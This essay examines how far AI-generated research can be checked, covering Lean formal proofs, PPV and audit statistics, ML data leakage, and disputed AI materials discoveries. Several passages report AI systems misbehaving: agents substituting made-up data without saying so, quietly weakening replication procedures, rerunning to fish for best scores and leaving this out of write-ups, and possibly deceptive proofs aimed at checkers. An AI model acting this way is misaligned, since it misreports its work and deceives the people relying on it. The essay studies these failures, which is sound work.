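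That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody could then prove the statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally restricted n to multiples of four, Lean would accept a short argument that Fermat knew, and a careless reader might think the whole theorem had been proved.

A two-line statement is easy to read, but the definitions of its terms can be long. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code beyond Lean's standard library, which human experts have checked. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its essential definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have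 checked all the definitions for the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But a faulty definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

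The checker can also go wrong, or an AI system can trick it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may try to deceive, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. It recommends increasingly strict precautions:

- Look for the marks that Lean displays when the kernel accepts a proof.
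- List the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the proof uses. This exposes gaps that the author has marked with the word "sorry", which Lean lets people write in place of a missing argument.
- Run the stored proof through the kernel again, in case other code slipped something past it.
- Write the statement separately in a file that people trust, build the proof where it cannot affect the rest of the computer, and test it against that statement with an independently written checker as well as Lean's own.

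People must still assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the checkers do not share a bug, and that whoever wrote the trusted statement made no mistake. In July 2026, a kernel bug caused Lean to accept an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers. skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers, who released a fix an hour after receiving the report. The independent checker nanoda did not have the same bug, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

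Running the check can also take more computing power than most mathematicians have at home. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, it was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory checking it. He could confirm that the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Proof checkers find errors in long proofs much more reliably than human readers do. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification. It also reports that in 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired version, which grew to more than 500 pages, did not pass a formal check until November 2026.

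### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 originally contained 722 manuscripts. About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, by Xena's count, while about a third of the results had formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine.

A result can have Lean code without its main theorem having been checked. Of 290 results with code, Xena found about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, and adds that OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is an impressive corollary from the paper rather than the conjecture itself. Excluding the 38 leaves about 250 results, or roughly 35 for every 100 manuscripts, which may help explain the two different shares.

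OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction. None of the three had Lean code. A proof checker would have stopped at the faulty step, but a person reading a prose proof can easily miss a wrong sign.

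Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4 percent, but that is not the error rate, since nobody had checked all the others. The papers with Lean code may not all be correct either, because as of mid-November people had still not systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect mismatches.

The August release was much easier to check. It ran to 249 pages, but every result had a Lean proof. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out, a reader who trusted Lean therefore only had to compare the formal statements of the ten results with the claims.

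Some people now want AI systems to formalize all of mathematics as quickly as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support the goal but think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. One obvious danger is a wrong definition in a shared library. Every later theorem that uses the definition would pass the checker but mean something slightly different from what readers think it means.

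### Is a machine-checked proof a priori knowledge?

Philosophers disagree about what kind of knowledge people get from a proof that only a computer has checked. Knowledge is a priori if its justification comes from reasoning alone, as with knowing that there is no largest prime, and empirical if its justification depends on observation. In 1979, after Appel and Haken had proved the Four Color Theorem with a computer, Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had begun to rely on a new kind of premise, that carefully written programs reliably give true outputs. He reasoned that only experience can support a claim about equipment, so knowledge of the theorem was empirical.

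Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998, in an argument that Duede and Davey defend. A mathematician halfway through a long proof may remember proving a lemma that morning. She does not stop to test her memory, and her paper does not list its reliability as a premise. She can rely on her memory unless she has reason to doubt it, and the lemma still rests on the reasoning she remembers. Burge thinks we can rely in the same way on a computer carrying out Appel and Haken's own method.

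He does not extend this to a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A long record of correct answers would be a good reason to believe the genius, but an empirical one. For Duede and Davey, a neural network is in the same position until somebody attaches a proof checker, which automates what people do when they check a proof by hand. Duede and Davey conclude that the checker's verdict gives people a priori knowledge, even if an opaque model wrote the proof and nobody could ever read it.

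A difficulty with this view is that Burge lets us rely on a machine only while there is no reason to doubt it. Lean's manual advises people to treat unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious, and the kernel has had at least one serious bug. A careful user therefore asks whether the software includes the latest fix and whether a separate checker also accepts the proof, which are questions about equipment. Duede and Davey could reply, as they do about Appel and Haken's tests of their computer, that such tests establish only that the machine is carrying out the reasoning, while the reasoning itself supports the theorem. Even so, Tymoczko's description seems closer to what mathematicians do with AI proofs. The disagreement makes little difference to how confident they should be in those proofs.

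### How much an imperfect check is worth

Outside mathematics, nearly every check lets some false claims through. How far people should believe a claim that has passed depends on the quality of the check and also on how many of the claims were true to begin with. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of passing claims that are true:

PPV = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of claims that are true, s is the rate at which true claims pass, and f is the rate at which false claims pass. The top line counts the true claims that pass, and the bottom line counts all claims that pass.

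Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 drug targets, of which 1 percent are real, and a laboratory test passes 90 percent of the real ones and 5 percent of the others. The test will pass 90 real targets and 495 false ones, so only about 15 percent of those that pass are real. If half of the proposals had been real, about 95 percent of those that passed would have been real. A test that worked well when scientists proposed a few carefully chosen ideas can therefore produce mostly false positives when an AI system proposes thousands of unlikely ones.

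When true claims are rare, stopping false claims matters far more than catching every true one. If the test passed all 100 real targets, the PPV would rise only from 15 to 17 percent. If it passed one false target in a thousand instead of one in twenty, the PPV would rise to 90 percent. Proof checkers have a great advantage here because they pass almost no false claims, as long as the formal statement is right.

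OpenAI's October release also began with a large pool: the company posed roughly 4,000 problems, and about 3,600 of them do not appear among the results. If the model had written a plausible but faulty proof for each of those 3,600, a screening step that let through one in a hundred would have added about 36 false solutions to the release.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that false claims that passed the first check are no more likely than other false claims to pass the second. With a second test of the same quality, 81 of the 90 real targets pass again, and so do about 25 of the 495 false ones. The PPV rises from 15 to 77 percent, but the two checks together reject 19 of the original 100 real targets.

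If the second test repeats all the errors of the original, the same 585 targets pass and the PPV stays at 15 percent. Even a modest overlap in errors makes the second test less useful. If one in ten of the 495 false targets has a flaw that neither test can detect, about 72 false targets pass both tests and the PPV is 53 percent. If half of them have such a flaw, the PPV is 24 percent. A repeat test by a second laboratory using the same chemical kit, or by a second model trained on the same data, may therefore add much less than it seems to.

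The rate f can also rise if the system gets more than one attempt. If an AI system rewrites a false claim twenty times, and each version has a separate 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If the system reports only a version that passes, people will think the claim passed a strict test, so they need to know how many attempts there were.

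### Random audits

The formula requires known error rates, and the simplest way to estimate one is to check some claims thoroughly. Suppose auditors check n claims picked at random from a large collection and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The auditors can then say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n, which is 3 percent after 100 checks and 1 percent after 300.

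This would be a sensible way to check the 400 or so October manuscripts that have no formal proof. If mathematicians drew sixty at random and found all sixty correct, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 5 percent of the whole group, or some twenty papers, were wrong. At a week per paper, this would take one reader a little over a year instead of eight. They still would not know which papers were wrong, so a mathematician who wanted to build on a particular theorem would have to check its proof.

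The auditors also have to be able to recognize an error. If they notice only half of the faulty claims they examine, the limit doubles to 6/n. If they can't detect a certain kind of fault at all, clean audits provide no evidence that it is absent, however many there are. Even perfect auditors would need about 30,000 clean checks to show that fewer than one claim in 10,000 is wrong. That is feasible if each check is a program that runs in a second, but not if each is a clinical trial.

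The limit applies only to the collection the auditors sampled. Finding no errors in three hundred checks on lowland oaks would put no limit on a model's errors for oaks on the mountain.

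## How often do data-driven findings fail when others re-examine them, and why?

Researchers who re-examine findings based on machine learning often discover serious mistakes, most of them ordinary. A common one is data leakage, in which a model learns from information it would not have in real use, inflating its test scores. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* is a running list, kept by Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, of papers that report leakage in their own fields. As of its latest update in May 2024, the list had 41 papers from 30 fields, which together reported errors in 648 studies.

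That is a count of known errors, not a failure rate. Twenty of the 41 papers state how many studies they examined, and together they found errors in 560 of 1,014, or 55 percent. The share ranges from 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. But people tend to review a field when they suspect trouble, and a review that found no leakage would not be on the list, so the rate across all such research could be well below 55 percent. In some fields it could be higher, because most reviewers read only the articles, and many errors are visible only in the code. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) describe their count as a lower bound in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. A study on the list may still have reached a true conclusion, since leakage shows only that its evidence was weaker than it looked.

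### How answers get into the test

Researchers train a model on some cases and score it on others, called the test set. The score estimates how well the model will do on new cases, provided nothing about the test cases influenced the training. Kapoor and Narayanan describe eight ways this goes wrong.

| Kind of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on the same cases they trained it on |
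| Preparing all the data together | They fill in missing values using training and test cases at once |
| Choosing inputs on all the data | They keep the measurements that best track a disease in every patient, including the test patients |
| Duplicates | The same scan is in both sets |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether patients take drugs for it |
| Data from the future | A model tested on events in 2010 has learned from events in 2012 |
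| Related cases | Images of one patient are in both sets, though the claim is about new patients |
| Unrepresentative test set | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

The last row is close to what other researchers call distribution shift. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage because, like other leakage, it produces a score too high for the claim it supports.

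Researchers can easily make the mistake of using all the data, including the test set, to choose a model's inputs, and this can produce a high score by chance alone. Suppose they have 10,000 yes-or-no measurements of each patient, all as unrelated to the disease as coin flips, and 20 patients in the test set. By chance, about 13 of the measurements will match the diagnosis in at least 17 of the 20 patients. If the researchers include those patients when choosing measurements, they will favor the ones that happened to match, and a model that uses them can score 85 percent. On the next 20 patients, it would score about 50 percent. An outsider who cannot follow the model sees only the 85 percent, which a real discovery could also produce.

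Publication in a leading journal is little protection against data leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper that *Nature* published in 2020, which had more than 600 citations by the time somebody found the leakage.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also checked whether findings in one field, civil war prediction, held up after they corrected the errors. Political scientists have studied civil war for decades with logistic regression, a simple method that gives each factor, such as a country's poverty rate, a weight and adds up the results. More recently, several papers reported far better results with complex models such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Some of the papers claimed nearly perfect predictions.

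Of 124 papers found in a search, twelve predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared all their code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the twelve, the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. All four had appeared in top journals.

In three of them, the problem came from how missing data were filled in. Records of poor and violent countries have many gaps, and researchers often have a program fill them with plausible values, a step called imputation. If the program uses the whole dataset, the values it fills in bring information about the test cases into the training data. If it also uses the column that records whether war broke out, those values can partly reveal the answer. The fourth paper gave its models inputs that were proxies for war.

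Kapoor and Narayanan then repeated the analyses without the leaks. They scored each model by how often it rated a case of war above a case of peace, the same kind of measure the seismologists used for aftershocks. In one paper, the complex models' lead over logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01. In the other three, the complex models did no better than logistic regression. Leakage had affected the simple models too, but the complex ones fit the false patterns it created more closely.

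According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan could check the papers only because the authors had shared all their materials, and papers whose code is private may be no better.

Some of the twelve papers also had too little data to support a comparison, even without leakage. One reported a score of 0.85 for a model of how conflicts escalate, but its test data included only 11 outbreaks of war. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the alternatives. Nine of the twelve gave no measure of uncertainty for such comparisons.

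### Weak baselines and missing failures

A model's score can be accurate and still mislead people if they compare it with a weak baseline, meaning a poor competitor. The best evidence of this comes from physics. Engineers predict how air and water move by solving partial differential equations, which relate changes across space to changes over time. Standard programs divide the space into small cells and calculate an approximate answer. Using more cells usually makes the answer more accurate but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to solve these equations faster.

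McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article up to April 2023 that compared the speed of a neural network with that of a standard method on equations related to fluids. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that the network outperformed the standard method. They then checked whether those 76 compared speeds at equal accuracy, or accuracies at equal speed, and whether they used a standard method that is efficient for the problem. Without the first rule, rerunning a standard program with fewer grid cells can make it appear a thousand times faster than itself. Sixty of the 76 articles, or 79 percent, broke at least one rule, 14 followed both, and two were unclear.

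McGreivy and Hakim also redid ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. One network was 12 times faster than the methods its authors had chosen, but 35 to 500 times slower than a direct method of solving the same equations. In the other three comparisons, the networks were still faster, but by less than first reported. The most cited article in the review had reported a network up to 1,000 times faster than a standard program on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, but the network was only 7 times faster than a program that needed 7 by 7 cells. The ten comparisons came mostly from well-known articles on simple shapes, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

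Someone outside the field may take "1,000 times faster" as a measure of how fast the network is, although most of the speedup may come from comparing it with a slow program. Simple baselines have also matched complex models in studies of genes and climate, and chemists have disputed some of the materials that AI systems reportedly discovered.

Readers are also unlikely to hear about the failures. McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of articles on machine learning for such equations. Of the 232 whose abstracts mentioned results, 220 mentioned only good ones and none mentioned only bad ones. They also looked at 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that specialists know to be slower than standard methods at this task. Only 5 of the 60 mentioned speed relative to standard methods in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform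 those methods. That contrast is less striking than it seems, because the group of 76 included only articles that compared speeds somewhere. Still, only 7 of the 60 reported the comparison anywhere in the text, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for so many to omit it. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of biased reporting but not proof.

### What people can check about AI scientists

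All these faults come from choices about which data to use, which competitor to race against and which results to report. An AI scientist, a system of AI agents that carries out several stages of research, makes many of these choices itself. To find out what a reader could check afterwards, Ding and colleagues examined the public record of 24 systems:

| What the developers made public | Share of 24 systems |
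|---|---|
| Code | 83% (20) |
| How they selected the reported result | 67% (16) |
| Random seeds or logs of the runs | 38% (9) |
| Any method of checking that an idea was new | 38% (9) |

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so without seeds or logs a reader can run the code but may not reproduce the original run. Ding and colleagues did not try to run any of the code. Their figure for novelty is rougher than their figures for released materials. When a second person labeled ten of the systems from their abstracts, the labels matched the originals 60 percent of the time for novelty and 90 percent for released materials.

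Public code can still leave a finding in doubt. *Position* (2026) notes that human researchers' articles often describe something different from what their code does.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for specific kinds of misconduct. They invented a puzzle about strings of colored shapes that neither system could have seen in training. To check whether the systems peeked at test answers, they flipped 20 or 30 percent of those answers at random. A method that didn't peek could then score no more than about 80 or 70 percent, so a higher score would have indicated peeking. Neither system peeked. But both sometimes replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data they had made up, and didn't mention it in the papers they wrote. Both also chose which experiments to report partly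 by their test scores, even when the other results were weak, which creates the same problem as choosing among measurements in the coin-flip example.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model judge whether finished papers contained such faults. It was right 51 percent of the time when given only the paper, about as good as guessing, and 74 percent when also given the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports later figures of 53.7 and 81.5 percent from the same research. Code also helps AI reviewers of human papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes one that found data leakage in a submitted paper's code that was not apparent from the text.

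### Repeating the work

Direct checks of AI-written papers are few and small. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025) tested an early system from the company Sakana AI, and 5 of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. It also cites a benchmark in which 34.2 percent of 231 runs by AI systems failed or gave flawed results. The benchmark's designers built every run around a dilemma about research integrity, so the rate should be lower in ordinary research.

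None of these is a standard replication study, in which independent researchers would draw AI-written papers at random and repeat the experiments. AI agents could in principle do this cheaply, but so far they are poor replicators. *Beyond Execution* (2026) found that only 13 of 30 attempts by agents to reproduce experiments were free of shortcuts. Sixteen stopped early, and in six the agent quietly weakened the procedure, for instance by training on less data when the computer ran out of memory. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that its agent, Faraday, failed to replicate several results the researchers were confident in. For now, an agent's failure to replicate a finding is weak evidence against it.

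Findings could also appear to have been replicated when nobody has tested them. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes "replication laundering", in which one AI system could cite another's claim as evidence, and the claim then returns to the literature looking like a confirmation.

### Handing over a whole project

Two studies in 2026 gave AI agents an open research problem and plenty of computing power. In one, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running the model Claude Opus 4.8, and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. Kirgis and colleagues preferred this to peer review, partly because developers can submit many AI-written papers and mention only those accepted. Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two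 committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

Each agent had six days and $3,000 for its own running costs, plus computing time for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent tried a few ways to detect when a model's data had changed. When these failed, it concluded that no signal inside the model could help, which Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called "a huge leap". The agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the same complaints and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

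Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of their team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, they released the reviews, and a repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same ways.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI with a numerical target. AI agents had to invent a way of training language models that would match the gain from a recent human method they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that gain after an adjustment for its method's slower training, or 35 percent on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

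Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Keeping the best of several runs inflates any noisy score. If a useless method's score typically varies by one point between runs, the best of ten runs will average about a point and a half too high. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both also understated how much their work drew on earlier work by others.

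Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of cheating in their agents' logs and found no significant amount. Their agents dropped attractive claims and reported negative results. One possible reason for the difference is that Epoch AI's agents had a number to beat, and luck can improve a number. Both studies tested models that are no longer the newest, though Epoch AI also tried two later ones, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human paper in training. Both still fell short of the paper's result, and Astra did not mention that it had started from the paper's method.

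### How much of this is due to opacity?

Most of these failures can happen even when people understand the model. Logistic regression is about as transparent as a method can be, and leakage inflated its scores for predicting civil war too. Someone who understood every weight in a fluid-flow network still wouldn't know that the method it was compared with was slow. Human researchers also report their best run and leave out the others.

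Opacity can make such faults harder to notice, but even a readable formula would not reveal every leak. A value contaminated by imputation looks like any other number, so a researcher has to check the code that produced it to find the problem.

Much of what readers cannot see of an AI scientist's work is hidden only because nobody has published it. The logs that raised the auditor's accuracy from 51 to 74 percent already existed, and developers could release them without first making the language model easier to understand.

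Opacity matters most when nobody has broken a rule. Kapoor and Narayanan cite models that learned to recognize pneumonia from one hospital's images and did worse on another's because the hospitals produced images in slightly different ways. As with the forester's oaks, being able to read how the models made their predictions might have revealed the problem, but researchers found it by trying the models at another hospital.

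## What happened when AI-predicted materials were made in the laboratory?

Chemists can test a predicted crystal by mixing the ingredients, heating them and seeing what forms. Several groups have now done this with predictions from AI systems or large databases. Researchers have spent longer arguing about what the experiments produced than it took to run them.

### How a crystal comes to count as stable

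A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in every direction. To predict whether a new crystal could exist, researchers calculate its energy, usually with density functional theory (DFT), a standard way of approximating how the electrons in a solid behave. They then compare that energy with the energy of every mixture of other substances that has the same overall composition, because the same atoms might have a lower energy in some other arrangement.

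Suppose the elements A and B form a known compound AB, whose energy is 100 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom below that of the separate elements, and somebody proposes a new compound, A₃B. It could split into AB and pure A, with half the atoms in each, and this mixture would average 50 meV per atom below the separate elements. If A₃B is only 40 meV per atom below them, splitting would lower its energy, so it counts as unstable. If it is 60 meV below them, it counts as stable, with a margin of 10 meV. On a graph of energy against composition, the stable compounds are the corners of a line, called the convex hull, that runs below all the other compounds.

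A material's place on the hull can change as researchers calculate the energies of more competing materials. These energies also normally describe crystals at absolute zero. *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) notes that chemists cannot readily make many of the materials on the hull, while some materials above it occur in nature.

### When two elements share a site

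A DFT calculation requires a specified element at each position, or site, in the crystal. But many real crystals have compositional disorder, meaning that different elements are scattered at random over the same set of sites. This happens to the sodium and potassium when table salt and potassium chloride form a mixed crystal. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of measured structures, holds about 220,000 entries. Jakob and colleagues found some kind of disorder in 47 percent of them, and in most of the disordered entries, two or more elements share a site.

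Since a calculation can't put half a sodium atom and half a potassium atom at one site, the large databases assign each site to a single element, which makes every predicted crystal ordered. An ordered pattern may well have the lowest energy at absolute zero, but heat favors disorder because there are far more ways to scatter atoms than to arrange them in order. For two elements that mix evenly, the advantage is kT ln 2 for each shared site, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C, this is about 76 meV. Unless the ordered pattern is lower in energy by more than this, the disordered one is more stable in the furnace, even if the calculation for absolute zero was correct.

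### GNoME's 2.2 million structures

The largest set of predictions came from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023). A neural network estimates the energies of candidate crystals, many of which come from swapping elements in known ones. DFT then recalculates the most promising candidates, and the results go back into the training data. After six rounds, DFT confirmed more than 80 percent of the structures that the network picked as stable, up from less than 6 percent at the start. The search found 2.2 million structures below the earlier hull. Because many of these compete with one another, 381,000 were left on the updated hull. Merchant and colleagues called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

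The 80 percent figure comes from checking the network's predictions against DFT calculations. It shows that the network reproduces DFT results well, but it is not evidence of what happens when someone tries to make the materials. The experimental support was that other researchers had independently made crystals matching 736 of the structures. Those matches are real successes, but they do not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the other structures chemists had tried and failed to make.

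In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten entries at random from the 384,870 in GNoME's public database of stable structures. All ten were essentially the same as known structures in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), though the known structures usually had higher symmetry. One entry, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, has hafnium, zirconium and niobium on separate sites. Hafnium and zirconium are so alike that they would almost certainly mix across these sites, and niobium would probably mix with them. The structure would then be essentially that of a known nitride of zirconium and iridium.

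Ten entries are a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, ten matches out of ten would be compatible with up to about a quarter of the database having no known counterpart. But Cheetham and Seshadri also looked at the symmetry of every entry. Artificial ordering lowers a crystal's symmetry, and the four most common symmetry types in the database, which cover about a third of it, all lack a center of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks a center, and it accounts for 1 percent of the structures there. About 11 percent of GNoME's entries also contain strongly radioactive elements, some of which exist only in minute quantities. Cheetham and Seshadri found the proposed compositions credible and expected some of them to be new, but had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds".

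They reached this conclusion without knowing anything about what the network had learned. Chemists can read GNoME's outputs, and one who knows that hafnium behaves like zirconium can object to a formula as soon as they see it.

The opacity of the network is probably not the main source of the trouble either. In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) sorted measured crystals into families with similar structures and counted how many other crystals fell into the families that existed by 2010. About 61 percent of later experimental discoveries did, compared with 36 percent of a sample of GNoME's structures and 36 percent of theoretical entries in the Materials Project, an older database of DFT calculations. This is a little hard to reconcile with Cheetham and Seshadri's ten matches, since an ordered copy of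 a known crystal should fall into the same family as the original. One possible reason is that the GNoME structures were a selected public sample of 5,000, which may not resemble the whole database.

Jakob and colleagues estimated how many of the structures in GNoME's database would be disordered if they were made. They trained a neural network on the ICSD to predict from a chemical formula alone whether elements will share a site, and it was right for 90 percent of the test cases. It classed 80 to 84 percent of GNoME's structures as likely to be disordered, compared with 39 to 47 percent of the Materials Project's predicted compounds. The GNoME figure is uncertain because GNoME's formulas are very different from most of those in the ICSD and tend to contain more elements. The network also flagged nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten entries, but nobody has made those ten crystals, so these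 predictions are untested.

### The A-Lab's 41 new materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) appeared in the same journal on the same day as the GNoME paper. It describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes predicted compounds. Software trained on published recipes chooses the ingredients and the temperature. Robot arms mix the powders, heat them and carry the product to an X-ray machine, and other software identifies what has formed. If the target compound makes up half of the sample or less, another program suggests a different recipe. The targets came from the Materials Project, and the researchers cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's data.

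In the original version of the paper, the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. With two more that people finished by hand, the total was 43. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through all 43 and concluded that none was new. They tallied the problems in the 36 cases where the target supposedly made up more than half of the sample:

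| Problem | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray data too poorly to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The researchers fitted a disordered structure in place of the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 |
| The compound is the predicted one, but somebody had already reported it | 3 |

Some cases had more than one problem. The 24 without evidence of order are the "two thirds" that Leeman and colleagues think were probably known disordered compounds. Five of the claimed materials are relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. By the critics' count, the A-Lab correctly made three of its 58 targets (5 percent). Other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

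Leeman and colleagues had to trace the X-ray data from published graphs, and they did not claim that their own fits were definitive or that the ordered crystals are impossible to make.

In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explained in *Author Correction* that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. After fitting the X-ray patterns again by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and called the other four inconclusive. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials".

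The corrected paper also states that making either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target counts as success. Szymanski and colleagues argue that this is fair because the databases can only represent ordered structures. Leeman and colleagues reply that order can change a material's magnetism, conductivity and catalytic behavior, so the two versions are different materials. They say that if only order distinguishes a predicted compound from a known one, the researchers must show that the compound they made is ordered.

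For the compounds that turned out disordered, the two sides largely agree about what the powder contains but disagree about what to call it. The A-Lab's definition is sensible for a laboratory that is learning recipes, because a recipe that puts the right elements into the right framework is worth keeping, but it cannot support a claim of discovery. The two sides also disagree about some facts. Leeman and colleagues considered half of the fits too poor to use, whereas Szymanski and colleagues maintain that in all 36 cases the data fit satisfactorily only if the target is present.

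### How the X-ray reading let the error through

A powdered crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which a detector records as a row of peaks. The positions and heights of the peaks depend on where the atoms are. To identify a sample, chemists use a method called Rietveld refinement, in which they propose a structure, calculate the peaks it would give, and adjust the details until the calculated peaks match the measured ones as closely as possible.

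The A-Lab automated both steps. For each target, the researchers trained a neural network on simulated patterns of known compounds containing the same elements and on the pattern calculated for the target. The lab identified what was in the sample by combining the predictions of one hundred variants of the network. A second program then adjusted the fit to minimize the difference between the calculated and measured patterns.

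Ordered and disordered versions of a compound share most of their peaks. Ordering may add a few small peaks or change the heights of others, sometimes too slightly to see. A score for the overall fit adds up mismatches across the whole pattern, so one small missing peak barely affects it, even if that peak shows whether the crystal is ordered. Leeman and colleagues give the example of Mg₃MnNi₃O₈. If the magnesium and nickel were ordered as predicted, one peak would be 59 percent as high as the tallest, instead of 33 percent. The measured peak was far lower than the A-Lab's model predicted, and a disordered compound of exactly this composition was reported in 1995. For another target, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the distinguishing peak would appear at an angle of 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees.

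Automation caused only part of the problem. When the automatic fit was poor and the researchers suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version themselves and counted a match as a success. Their method of selecting targets also let in known compounds. They picked entries that the Materials Project marks as theoretical, meaning absent from the ICSD. The Materials Project contains no disordered crystals, so an ordered version of a known disordered compound passes this filter as new.

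The A-Lab interpreted its products by starting from the structure that the database had predicted, so a wrong prediction could affect the interpretation even though it had no effect on what formed in the furnaces. Leeman and colleagues recommend instead checking first whether known substances can explain the diffraction pattern, and concluding that something is new only if they can't.

### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

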